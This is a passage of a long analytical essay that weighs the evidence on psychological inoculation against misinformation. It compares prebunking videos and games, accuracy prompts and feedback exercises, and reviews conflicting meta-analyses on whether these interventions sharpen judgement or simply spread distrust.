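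Roozenbeek and colleagues put the average gain in correct answers at about 5%. They measured it with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. The same *h* can correspond to different gains in percentage points, depending on how many people answered correctly to begin with, but the gain is at most about half of *h*.

| Headline (paraphrased) | *h* | Largest possible gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
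| An airline's heartwarming gesture to passengers | 0.01* | 0.5 |
| Terrible care for a sick pensioner in hospital | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| A horrific TV show inspiring dangerous stunts | 0.08 | 4 |
| Improve education or deal with street crime | 0.21 | 10.5 |
| Caffeine works for four hours or not at all | 0.06* | 3 |
| Part of the solution or part of the problem | 0.13 | 6.5 |
| All six | 0.09 | 4.5 |

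So at most one more person in every 22 picked the right answer. The researchers had decided in advance that an *h* below 0.10 would be too small to matter much, and the average effect was just under that threshold. The false-dichotomy video was above it (0.13), but the emotional-language video was not (0.05). At five cents per view, each additional correct answer cost a little over a dollar in the best case. That is cheap for a public campaign if the additional correct answers have some value.

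The study shows that people who watch one of these videos during ordinary browsing are slightly better, most of a day later, at naming the technique in a headline they have never seen. With over 22,000 answers, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But besides lacking neutral headlines, the test asks each person only one question with four options, so it can't separate those who guessed right from those who knew the answer. It also tests vocabulary. Someone may have always felt that "either education or crime" was a silly choice without knowing that it is called a false dichotomy. The video would help that person answer correctly without making them any harder to fool. This could be one reason the gain was larger for false dichotomies than for emotional language, whose name is self-explanatory.

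The two groups may also have differed in patience. The viewers in the study had let the advertisement run for at least 30 seconds when they could have skipped it. The comparison group was not shown the advertisement, so it also included people who would have skipped it. If patient viewers are better at such questions anyway, the advertisement did not cause all of the gain. The size of this bias is unknown, but with a gain of four or five points, even a small one would matter.

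### Which techniques are fallacies

A fallacy is an argument that seems to support its conclusion but doesn't. Only some of the techniques above are fallacies. Sophistical reasoning, the deliberate use of fallacies, can mislead people without any false news, so lessons about fallacies should help people judge debates and sales pitches as well as social media posts.

A false dichotomy is the clearest case. If there really were only two options, ruling one out would prove the other, so the reasoning is valid and the mistake is in the list of options. An ad hominem attack gives a reason to dislike the speaker instead of a reason to reject the argument. Incoherence is also a fault of logic. Someone who says that thermometers are too unreliable to show warming, and also that they show cooling, can't be right about both. Citing fake experts is a faulty appeal to authority.

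Scapegoating is a fallacy when it blames a group for something the group did not cause, but much of its force comes from hostility toward the group. Emotional language is not an argument, and it isn't always manipulative. Roozenbeek and colleagues acknowledged this and had to run a separate analysis to check that their emotional posts differed from the neutral ones as intended. False balance misleads through selection. Each side's argument may be reasonable, but readers wrongly infer that equal space means equal support. In *Bad News*, discrediting opponents overlaps with ad hominem attacks, while impersonation is a lie about who is speaking, which checking the argument's logic will not expose.

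People need some knowledge of the subject to recognize even real fallacies. Some choices really do have only two options, so nobody can tell that "caffeine keeps you awake for four hours or has no effect" is a false dichotomy without knowing that caffeine can do something in between.

The lessons can also interfere with each other. The fake-experts inoculation teaches people to question the credentials of whoever is making a claim, and the ad hominem video teaches them to be wary of attacks on people. Both lessons are right, because credentials matter only when an argument relies on someone's authority rather than on evidence that anyone can check. But a 90-second video leaves little time to explain this, and someone who learned only the labels could dismiss a fair objection to a fake expert as an ad hominem attack.

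### Chatbots that adapt to the reader

Essays and videos give everyone the same lesson, whatever they already believe. In *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to fit the inoculation to the person. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, argued against something the user believed, then guided the user to refute that argument, building on the user's own reasoning.

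The experiment closely followed McGuire's, including the 15-point scale and a topic on dental hygiene. Each of the 61 people in the analysis covered four topics, each with a different treatment: the chatbot, a supportive essay, writing their own refutations, or nothing. After each treatment they read a persuasive attack.

| Treatment | Fall in certainty from just before the attack to after it | Fall over the whole lesson |
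|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Reading a supportive essay | 1.80 | 0.54 |
| Writing refutations | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Chatbot | 0.50 | 1.35 |

The attack did much less damage after the chatbot than after no treatment, a statistically significant difference. The chatbot's lead over reading and writing was not significant (*p* = 0.07 and 0.08). It became significant when the researchers subtracted each person's no-treatment result to adjust for differences in how easily people are persuaded. That is puzzling, because each person had every treatment, so subtracting the same number from both sides of the comparison should not change the difference. The change may come from which extreme scores the researchers removed. Over the whole lesson, certainty fell least with the supportive essay, though no individual treatments differed significantly on that measure. The study shows that a chatbot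 can inoculate people, but not that it does so better than older methods.

It also doesn't test the prebunking view directly, because the chatbot refuted the same misconceptions that the attack then used, which makes it an issue-based inoculation. Szabó and colleagues also describe a technique-based use of language models, a game by Tang and Sergeeva (2025) in which players learn misinformation tactics by trying to persuade a simulated public made up of chatbots.

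Other researchers they cite have used language models to identify misinformation and deploy refutations automatically. If that becomes reliable, it will weaken the argument that claims are too numerous to refute one at a time, since each refutation would take almost no effort. Teaching the technique would still have an advantage, because somebody would still have to decide which claims are false, and people would still have to see the refutation before the claim.

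## The rival view: attention and practice do the work

A prebunking game or video delivers a weakened dose and also gets people thinking about misinformation. Researchers usually then ask them to judge a set of posts, which gives them practice. Some psychologists accept that people sometimes do better after such a treatment but doubt that the dose is the reason. People may do better because they have started to ask whether things are true, or because they have practised judging and learned from their mistakes.

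### Reminding people about accuracy

Gordon Pennycook, a psychologist at Cornell, explains the attention account in a podcast interview, Cornell Chronicle's *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a ‘prebunking’ technique*. He thinks most people care about the truth but often don't consider it when they share a post. They are thinking about whether it is important, makes them look good and will be liked by others. If he is right, these people mainly need a reminder to consider the truth, which an accuracy prompt provides without teaching them about manipulation.

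Pennycook and Rand, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined 20 experiments that their own group had completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included every relevant experiment regardless of its result. The prompts improved the quality of the news people were willing to share, mainly by making them less willing to share false headlines.

This is a problem for the video experiments. Roozenbeek and colleagues' control group watched a video about freezer burn, which doesn't remind viewers about accuracy. The other group's more selective sharing could have come from the lesson about manipulation or from the reminder about accuracy that came with it.

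### A lesson about emotion, with and without the reminder

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested inoculation and accuracy prompts separately and together. Their co-authors included Beth Goldberg and Stephan Lewandowsky, who had also worked on Roozenbeek and colleagues' videos. Technology companies were already using such inoculations around the world, but most earlier studies had tested only whether people could identify a manipulation technique, often in invented posts that made no true or false claim. Those studies couldn't show whether inoculation made people's beliefs more accurate.

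The team ran five online studies with 7,286 participants. They based their headlines on real examples of true and false news and varied whether each one used emotional manipulation, so a headline could be true and emotional or false and calm. The inoculation was a video of about a minute and a half that teaches people to watch for emotional language. The combined treatment added a short clip about the importance of being vigilant and not falling for falsehoods.

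The video alone made people better at identifying emotional manipulation, as in earlier studies, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The accuracy prompt alone did not help people tell them apart either. Combining the two did, because people believed the true headlines more.

Pennycook's explanation for the video's failure is that a technique is not a sign of falsehood. Some true events are disgusting, and honest journalists use emotional language too. Whether a lesson about emotion improves accuracy therefore depends on what people go on to read. Suppose that it lowers belief in every emotional headline by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and does nothing to calm ones. Then:

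change in discernment = 0.4 × (share of false headlines that are emotional − share of true headlines that are emotional)

| Emotional among false headlines | Emotional among true headlines | Fall in belief, false | Fall in belief, true | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.12 | +0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The numbers are invented for illustration. The same lesson helps in the first row, has no effect in the second and does harm in the third, although people learned it equally well in all three.

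This also limits what the null result shows. If a test uses emotion equally often in true and false headlines, a lesson about emotion can't improve discernment. It could still help on a real social media feed if false posts there are more emotional than true ones. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code the persuasion strategies in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and found emotional appeals in about 65% of them. They did not code ordinary true news, so their data can't show whether false posts are more emotional.

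It is less clear why adding the prompt helped. Pennycook says it puts the lesson in the context of truth and falsity, so people apply what they learned to judging what is true. A general lack of attention can't be the whole explanation, because people rating a headline's accuracy are already thinking about accuracy. That may also be why the prompt alone did so little, although it had worked on sharing.

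A defender of inoculation could argue that telling people to be vigilant against misinformation is close to a forewarning, which is already part of an inoculation, so the researchers had only strengthened the threat. But a stronger threat should mainly make people doubt false headlines, and here the gain came from true ones. The studies also covered only emotional manipulation, which is unusually weakly linked to falsehood. A lesson about a real fallacy, such as the false dichotomy, might do better without a prompt because the fallacy is itself a mistake.

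### Practice with feedback

The best evidence for practice comes partly from the games' own designers. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, added short exercises to the end of two games, *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*. In *Harmony Square*, the player is a secret operative who stirs up trouble in a peaceful community during an election.

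In their first experiment, 191 people rated the reliability of some posts, played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts. After each of these ratings, half of them received feedback on whether the post was real or fake, whether they had rated it correctly and which technique it used. Everyone rated the original posts again a week later, without feedback. Since both groups had played the game and practised on the same posts, the comparison isolates the effect of the feedback.

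Players without feedback trusted misinformation slightly less after a week (a fall of 0.14 standard deviations) and real news about as much as before. Compared with them, the feedback group's trust in misinformation fell by a further 0.56 standard deviations and its trust in real news rose by 1.03. The feedback had several components, so the researchers separated them in a second experiment with just over 300 people in the UK. The table shows how much more each group's ratings changed over the week than those of people who only played the game, in standard deviations.

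| Feedback after each rating | Trust in misinformation | Trust in real news |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | −0.35 | +0.47 |
| Right or wrong, plus the technique | −0.21* | +0.41 |
| Right or wrong, plus the ideal rating (1 or 7) | −0.71 | +0.74 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.)

The second row is a problem for the prebunking view. People in that group also had to identify the technique in each post, the skill that technique-based inoculation is supposed to teach, and could reread the explanations. They still did significantly worse on misinformation than people who were told only whether their answers were right. Leder and colleagues suggest that the group may have concentrated on guessing the technique rather than judging reliability.

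The last group did best, but partly because its members had learned how to fill in the scale. About half of them gave misinformation the lowest possible rating. Leder and colleagues concede that this feedback rewards black-and-white thinking, and the feedback in the first experiment also rewarded extreme answers.

They then tested simpler exercises on people who were playing the games online. *Harmony Square* players judged whether five headlines were misleading and received feedback on whether they were right and why. Players who flagged an ordinary headline saw a warning against being too skeptical. *Bad News* players judged four headlines and also picked the technique. The table shows how reliability ratings changed from before the game to after it, on a seven-point scale.

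| | Misinformation | Real news | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square* with feedback | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* with feedback | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

Without feedback, players came to trust everything less, and their discernment hardly changed. With feedback, they lost less of their trust in misinformation but gained trust in real news, so they mostly learned when not to be suspicious. The gain came from true items, as it did when Pennycook and colleagues added the accuracy prompt. (This comparison is weaker than the first two experiments because the researchers collected the data with and without feedback in different weeks, so the players may have differed.)

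These results show that feedback improves the games, but not that it would work without them. Leder and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested feedback alone. Some of their feedback also resembled another dose of inoculation, because it refuted a weak example of manipulation. For instance, after judging a headline about a microchip company in "Big Pharma's hometown", players read that it hinted at a hidden conspiracy without evidence. Only the right-or-wrong feedback was pure practice, and it too came after a full game.

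Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023), in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, tested practice alone. They reasoned that people might learn to recognize fake news as they learn to recognize bird species, by classifying many examples and finding out each time whether they were right. Their training used 42 headlines, half true and half false, in either a plain version or one with badges and a progress bar. Other participants played *Bad News* or did nothing. All 282 people then rated 36 new headlines.

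The four groups did equally well, and the statistical analysis gave very strong evidence that there was no difference between them. If practice were enough, both training groups should have beaten the group that did nothing, and if the dose were enough, the *Bad News* players should have. The training may have been too weak, though. Its headlines showed their sources and the test headlines did not, so people who had learned to rely on the source could not do so in the test. Nobody explained the trainees' mistakes to them, either.

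Practice failed without a lesson and worked after one. The accuracy prompt followed the same pattern in Pennycook and colleagues' studies. This suggests the weakened dose matters, but people need something else to use it well. But the evidence for practice comes from separate studies with different headlines, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

### What the proponents answer

Proponents of technique-based inoculation can reply that their critics use the wrong test. The videos teach people to recognize manipulation, so researchers should measure that skill. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, argue that complete falsehoods are rarer than content that combines some truth with a manipulation technique. They cite an estimate that misleading headlines, such as the *Chicago Tribune*'s about the doctor who died after a vaccination, were 46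 times more damaging to people's intentions to get vaccinated than falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged.

This is a good reason to measure recognition, but the results are mixed on that measure too. Biddlestone and colleagues tested six new videos on about 1,600 people in the UK and 1,600 in the US. Every video led people to rate posts that used its technique as more manipulative, but in the main comparisons only two significantly widened the gap between the ratings of those posts and of similar neutral ones. Those two videos were about polarization and the straw man fallacy, which means attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument.

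Biddlestone and colleagues blame some of this on the test posts. One of their "non-manipulative" posts said that in the 1950s Exxon had discovered the damage done by fossil fuels and then funded media stories to distract from it. They describe this as possibly "a true conspiracy theory", so someone who had learned to flag talk of secret plots might reasonably flag it. The example supports both sides, because it shows how hard it is to write a fair test of recognition and also that someone can recognize a technique correctly without knowing whether the claim is true.

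They also call the inconsistent results secondary to the aim of providing videos that can reach many people. That is a weaker argument, since reaching millions is useful only if the videos do them some good. Leder and colleagues make a better case for the games on similar grounds. Many people choose to play games, but few would choose to rate headlines and read corrections, so the games may be a useful way to deliver practice. But this argument would hold even if the weakened dose had no effect of its own.

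Leder and colleagues also extend the vaccine analogy to cover feedback, noting that immune cells learn by trial and error. The extended analogy may help people design better games, but it doesn't help settle the dispute, because if feedback counts as part of inoculation, any evidence that feedback works also supports inoculation.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Guo and colleagues came closest to the necessary comparison. They gave 749 American adults one of several briefings or none, then had them rate true and false claims. One briefing was an accuracy prompt. Another was a lesson on common persuasion strategies, with three practice claims and feedback, and some people also read a reminder that a claim can use these strategies and still be true. Neither the prompt nor the lesson with the reminder significantly improved average discernment. On unfamiliar claims, however,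 the lesson with the reminder widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a non-significant 0.07 for the prompt.

That is modest evidence for teaching over attention. But the lesson combined explanation, practice and feedback, and nobody received both the lesson and the prompt.

A factorial experiment would solve this by independently varying five ingredients: a warning, a weakened example, a refutation, feedback and an accuracy prompt. Each would be present or absent, making 2⁵ = 32 groups. Everyone would judge the same practice posts, and the half assigned to feedback would learn the answers. The final test would include true and false posts, with and without manipulation. Some participants would rate how manipulative the posts were and others would judge whether they were true, because asking about truth is itself an accuracy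 prompt.

| Account | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The weakened dose does the work | The example and refutation together help people who get no feedback or prompt |
| Attention does the work | The prompt helps as much without the example and refutation as with them |
| Practice does the work | Feedback helps as much without the example and refutation as with them |
| The dose needs help | The prompt or feedback helps mainly people who also got the example and refutation |

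This 32-group experiment is more practical than it sounds, because researchers can compare everyone who got feedback with everyone who didn't, whatever else they received. With N participants, the standard error of the difference between those two halves is about 2/√N standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires a standard error of about 0.07, or roughly 800 people in total.

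To test whether feedback helps more when people have also read a refutation, researchers must compare two differences, each based on half the participants. This doubles the standard error to 4/√N, so they would need four times as many people, or about 3,100. That is less than half the number Pennycook and colleagues recruited for their five studies.

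## Does inoculation sharpen judgement or spread distrust?

Without feedback, players of *Harmony Square* lost about as much trust in real news as in misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) had already argued in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that such games generally make players more likely to call any post false but no better at telling which are false, like Group B in the worked example.

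They think this could do more harm than good, because someone who doubts the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may refuse one, which endangers other people too. They consider this much more serious than vandalizing a 5G tower, which someone may do if they believe that the towers spread the virus.

### The charge against the games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for experiments on inoculation games in which people had rated both true and false items and for which they could get the raw data. Five of the 41 papers they considered qualified, all by the games' designers and their collaborators. Four were about *Bad News*, and the fifth was about *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game that teaches three techniques behind COVID-19 misinformation: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories. The data came from 17,867 participants (counting 480 of them twice) in eight groups that played one of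 the games and five that played *Tetris* or no game.

The original papers concentrated on false items. In the *Tetris* experiment by Basol and colleagues, participants rated 18 misleading posts and three true ones, but the published paper never mentioned the true ones. When the designers did report both, they interpreted a larger fall in trust for false items than for true ones as a sign of better judgement.

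That inference is unsafe. Suppose people call 50% of false posts and 15% of true posts false, and then become more suspicious of everything, so that their cut-off moves by 0.3 standard deviations. They will now call 62% of false posts and 23% of true posts false. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, has risen from 35 to 39 points, although d′ has not changed.

Research on police lineups had run into the same problem. For years, psychologists believed that witnesses did better when they saw the people in a lineup one at a time rather than all together. They relied partly on the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications, which can rise just because witnesses become more cautious. Mickes and colleagues plotted ROC curves in 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion.

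Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used AUC for discrimination. For the response criterion they used an index called B″D. Let T be the share of true items that a person calls true, and W the share of false items that the person wrongly calls true. Then:

B″D = [(1 − T)(1 − W) − TW] / [(1 − T)(1 − W) + TW]

The index is 0 for someone who leans neither way and rises toward 1 as they become more reluctant to call anything true. Suspicion therefore gives a positive index, although it gave a negative criterion in the worked example. In that example, the index is 0 for Group A and 0.49 for Group B. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated the index at six cut-offs on the rating scale and averaged the results.

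Four of the experiments are the most informative because they randomly assigned people to an inoculation game or to *Tetris*. The table gives the average before the game and the average over all later tests.

| Experiment | AUC, inoculation game | AUC, *Tetris* | B″D, inoculation game | B″D, *Tetris* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 198 people | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
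| *Bad News*, 118 people | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 110 people | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 386 people | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Suspicion rose much more among people who played an inoculation game than among people who played *Tetris*. Discrimination, the ability to tell true news from false, barely changed in either group. Pooling all 13 groups, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that the games raised the suspicion index more than the controls did (*d* = 0.41, *p* = 0.012), but found no significant difference in discrimination, measured by AUC (*d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.61).

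The evidence that inoculation increases suspicion is fairly strong, though the pooled figure probably overstates the size of the effect. The three largest effects (0.84, 0.87 and 1.40) all come from groups for which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had to convert *d* from a different statistic. In the other five groups that played a game, the effect ranged from 0.07 to 0.47.

The evidence that the games don't improve judgement is weaker than the paper's title implies. The reported test statistic gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the games' advantage in AUC, which is consistent with a useful gain. In all four experiments in the table, AUC also changed slightly more favorably in the game group than in the *Tetris* group, by 0.01 to 0.03. That could be chance, but a small real gain would produce the same pattern.

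Even the added suspicion has two possible explanations, and both produce the same numbers. Players may see the same evidence in each post as before but demand more of it, in which case the game taught them nothing specific. Or they may see less evidence of truth in every post, because they now notice polarization and emotional language in real news too. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a study of six reputable American newspapers whose COVID-19 coverage was highly polarized. If real news is full of these techniques, a player who trusts it less may have learned the lesson correctly.

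### Evidence from outside the designers' group

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports tests by four student teams of 353 students at the University of Victoria, using 24 false and eight true posts. Among *Bad News* players, belief in false posts fell by *d* = 0.58, close to the 0.60 that Basol and colleagues had reported for the game's advantage over *Tetris*, but belief in true posts also fell, by 0.51. Players did not get better at telling true posts from false ones, as measured by AUC, and a Bayesian test favored no difference between the groups by about eight to one. Only one of the four teams found that the game lowered belief significantly more for false posts than for true ones, and that result was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.04).

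Tom Stafford's newsletter post about the dispute, *Helping people spot misinformation*, cites another independent experiment, by Hoes and colleagues (2024). By his account, it also found that people were more skeptical after inoculation but no better at telling true information from false.

Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, also working independently of the designers, compared *Bad News* with practice and found neither an improvement in judgement nor an increase in suspicion. They used a larger set of true and false headlines that had circulated online, which suggests that the added suspicion may depend on what people are asked to rate.

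The main exception is an Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues, in which people told true headlines from false ones considerably better after playing *Bad News*. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed it too and listed several possible reasons for the different result. The game may work better outside Western countries. But the study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it, so the second set may just have been easier.

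### The pooled evidence

Simchon and colleagues, on the designers' side, replied with a larger analysis that applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Their hierarchical Bayesian model estimates each experiment's effect together with the overall effect, which pulls results from small experiments toward the average. Both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news, and neither made people more suspicious in general.

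Stafford explains that the main graph in the analysis plots one ROC curve for inoculated people and one for controls. The inoculated curve is closer to perfect performance along its whole length, so the improvement does not depend on where people set their cut-off. He also praises the analysis for its open data and preregistration.

A preprint, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that inoculation, media literacy lessons and writing letters to older people all made people more likely to judge information false without helping them tell false information from true. The preprint is a network meta-analysis of individual data from 30,530 participants in 30 experiments. This method compares several treatments at once. Treatments that were never tested against each other can be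 compared indirectly through one they share, usually the control.

In the supplement's main analysis, only 729 of the 19,260 participants received an inoculation. Their d′ was 0.002 higher than that of controls (95% interval −0.127 to 0.144), and their criterion was 0.104 stricter (0.008 to 0.212). Media literacy lessons, given to 5,015 people, had almost the same effect on the criterion (0.106) and a larger effect on d′ (0.078), though the interval for d′ only just included zero. Inoculation therefore doesn't seem to be the only intervention that adds suspicion. Paying people for correct answers improved d′ by 0.199 and didn't change the criterion, which fits the view that attention matters.

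A third analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants and didn't use signal detection theory. Inoculation lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by *d* = 0.36 and raised that of real information by 0.20. It improved discernment by 0.20 (0.13 to 0.28) for credibility and 0.18 (0.12 to 0.24) for sharing.

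The rise in trust in real information seems to count against the charge that inoculation spreads distrust, but some of it may come simply from telling people the facts. The effect was strongest for climate change, where inoculation studies often state a true fact, such as the 97% consensus, and then ask people about it. People who believe the fact more after reading it haven't necessarily become better at judging anything else.

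The 0.20 for discernment in Lu and colleagues' analysis also doesn't show whether people judged claims better or only changed their cut-off for believing them. The analysis counted both videos and games as active inoculation, so its finding that passive inoculation works better means that graphics and courses worked better than videos and games. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which published the analysis, added a commentary and a correction in 2025. The figures above are from the corrected version.

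Another preprint, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, has the most participants of all (85,373 in 40 studies), but it can't distinguish sharper judgement from general distrust because it covers only misleading content. Inoculated people found that content less credible (*d* = 0.35) and were less willing to share it (*d* = 0.23).

| Analysis | Kind of inoculation | People | Effect on telling true from false | Effect on readiness to call items false |
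|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Two games | 17,867 | *d* = 0.08 (−0.22 to 0.38) | *d* = 0.41 (0.09 to 0.73) |
| Network meta-analysis, main analysis | Several | 19,260, of whom 729 inoculated | d′ higher by 0.002 (−0.127 to 0.144) | Criterion stricter by 0.104 (0.008 to 0.212) |
| Simchon and colleagues | Games and videos | 37,025 | Improved | No increase |
| Lu and colleagues | Graphics, courses, videos and games | 42,530 | Discernment *d* = 0.20 (0.13 to 0.28) | Not measured |

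(The units differ between rows. The intervals in the first row follow from the reported test statistics.)

### Why the analyses disagree

The analyses' results on judgement are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. With only 729 inoculated people, the network meta-analysis can't rule out a gain in d′ of 0.14, which would raise AUC from 0.77 to 0.80 for someone who starts at a d′ of 1.05, as in the worked example. The interval around Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's estimate is also wide. If inoculation improves discrimination a little, an analysis of 33 experiments could detect the gain while the other two missed it.

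The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain away, since two analyses found an increase and the largest signal detection analysis found none.

One difference between the analyses is the interventions they cover. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had data on only two games, whereas Simchon and colleagues also included videos. The network meta-analysis can't include much of the video data in its main estimate either. About 3,200 people watched an inoculation video in Roozenbeek and colleagues' laboratory experiments alone, more than four times the number of inoculated people in that estimate. But videos can't fully explain the different results, because Simchon and colleagues report the same pattern for games.

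The video experiments also tested people on manipulative and neutral posts, which match the lesson more closely than true and false headlines do. Pennycook and colleagues found that getting better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones need not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones.

To calculate d′, the network meta-analysis had to classify each rating as "true" or "false". On a scale with an odd number of points, the midpoint is neither, so midpoint ratings were treated as missing and participants with missing values were excluded. This removed 27.68% of the participants. The studies of *Bad News* used seven-point scales, so the rule probably excluded many of their participants. People who never choose the midpoint may be unusually decisive, and if a game makes people more confident, the rule would also exclude different kinds of people from the game and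 control groups. The preprint's sensitivity analysis, which kept only studies with even-numbered scales, included nobody who had received an inoculation, so it can't show whether the exclusions affected the result for inoculation.

The source of the data does not fully explain the disagreement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham worked entirely with the designers' data and still reached the critical conclusion. The network meta-analysis also used the feedback experiments by Leder and colleagues, whose team included two of the games' designers.

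Stafford objects that all 33 experiments analysed by Simchon and colleagues come from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw, such as test items with clear but unrealistic signs of being false. People could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. He therefore doesn't think the experiments should count as 33 times the evidence of one contrary report. He has no evidence of such a flaw, and the analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works.

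Researchers on both sides have a stake in the result. Van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who co-wrote Simchon and colleagues' analysis, also worked on the games or videos. Van der Linden, Roozenbeek and Biddlestone peer-reviewed Lu and colleagues' paper. Journals usually ask experts to review, and in a small field these tend to be the people who built it. On the other side, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham had developed a competing method, practice with feedback. None of this shows that anyone's analysis is wrong, but it makes data from outside teams more valuable.

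### How the test items can produce either answer

Researchers on both sides attribute results they doubt to the choice of test items. When players of *Go Viral!* came to trust real news less, the game's designers suggested that this reflected the particular items rather than general skepticism. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham likewise attributed the apparent improvement in *Bad News* players' judgement to the items used.

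Their best example is the first large survey inside *Bad News*, in which 13,564 players rated the same posts before and after the game. AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But only two of the posts were true, one saying that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and the other that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players gave these the highest possible reliability rating 60% of the time, compared with about 10% for the true posts in the *Tetris* experiment, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl. The game could not make people doubt that Trump wanted a wall, but it could easily make them doubt the false posts, which were inventions such as a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*.

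Suppose a game makes every unfamiliar post seem 0.3 standard deviations more false but doesn't change how people judge familiar posts. The game would teach them nothing about telling true from false.

| Posts in the test | False posts called false | True posts called false | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar false, famous true | 70% → 79% | 5% → 5% | 2.17 → 2.47 |
| Unfamiliar false, unfamiliar true | 70% → 79% | 30% → 41% | 1.05 → 1.05 |
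| Famous false, unfamiliar true | 95% → 95% | 30% → 41% | 2.17 → 1.87 |

The same game appears to sharpen judgement, leave it unchanged or damage it, depending on which posts the researchers chose. Using signal detection theory doesn't prevent this, since d′ itself changes in the first and third rows.

Something similar appears in real data from a later *Bad News* experiment, which used two sets of posts. Before the game, participants' ratings of true and false posts differed by 1.77 points on the seven-point scale in the first set and by 2.48 in the second. Suspicion rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on the B″D index for the first set, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 for the second. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mostly affect posts people are unsure about.

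Adding participants doesn't make up for testing only a few true posts. If a game's effect varies from one true post to another with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over two posts has a standard error of about 0.21, however many people rate them. With 100 posts it would be 0.03.

The proportion of true posts matters too. The *Tetris* experiment had 18 false posts and three true ones. Someone who worked this out and wanted to be right as often as possible should call nearly everything false. In signal detection theory, with bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is:

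criterion = −ln(false posts ÷ true posts) / d′

With d′ at 1.05, that cut-off is −1.71. A person using it would call about 99% of the false posts and 88% of the true posts false, and would be right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who leaned neither way. Participants don't know the proportion of false posts in advance, but they may learn something about it during the first test and so become more suspicious in the second. This may be why the *Tetris* players also became slightly more suspicious.

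The lopsided mixture of true and false posts can't account for the whole effect of the games. The *Tetris* players saw the same mixture as the *Bad News* players and changed much less, and the *Go Viral!* players became more suspicious after rating equal numbers of true and false posts. A game about fake news may lead people to expect more of it in the test that follows, but nobody has separated that expectation from a lasting change in what they trust.

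### A study that would settle it

The most useful change would be to select posts at random instead of having researchers choose them. They could draw several hundred from what people see on social media, have fact-checkers who know nothing about the experiment sort the true from the false, and give each participant a different random selection to rate. The results would then apply to posts in general, whereas existing results apply to the few that researchers picked.

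Researchers should also vary the share of false posts in the test. In both the inoculated and control groups, some participants would see a test in which one post in ten was false, others half and others, as in the *Tetris* experiment, six in seven. If inoculated people become more suspicious than controls only when most posts are false, the test is probably responsible for much of the distrust. If they become more suspicious even when nine posts in ten are true, the critics are right about how people would treat ordinary news.

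Ideally, the designers and their critics would run this experiment together and agree on the analysis beforehand. The experiment should include a game, a video and a control group. A fourth group could get the reminder from Guo and colleagues' experiment that a claim can use manipulative techniques and still be true. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, they would need about 1,570 people per group.

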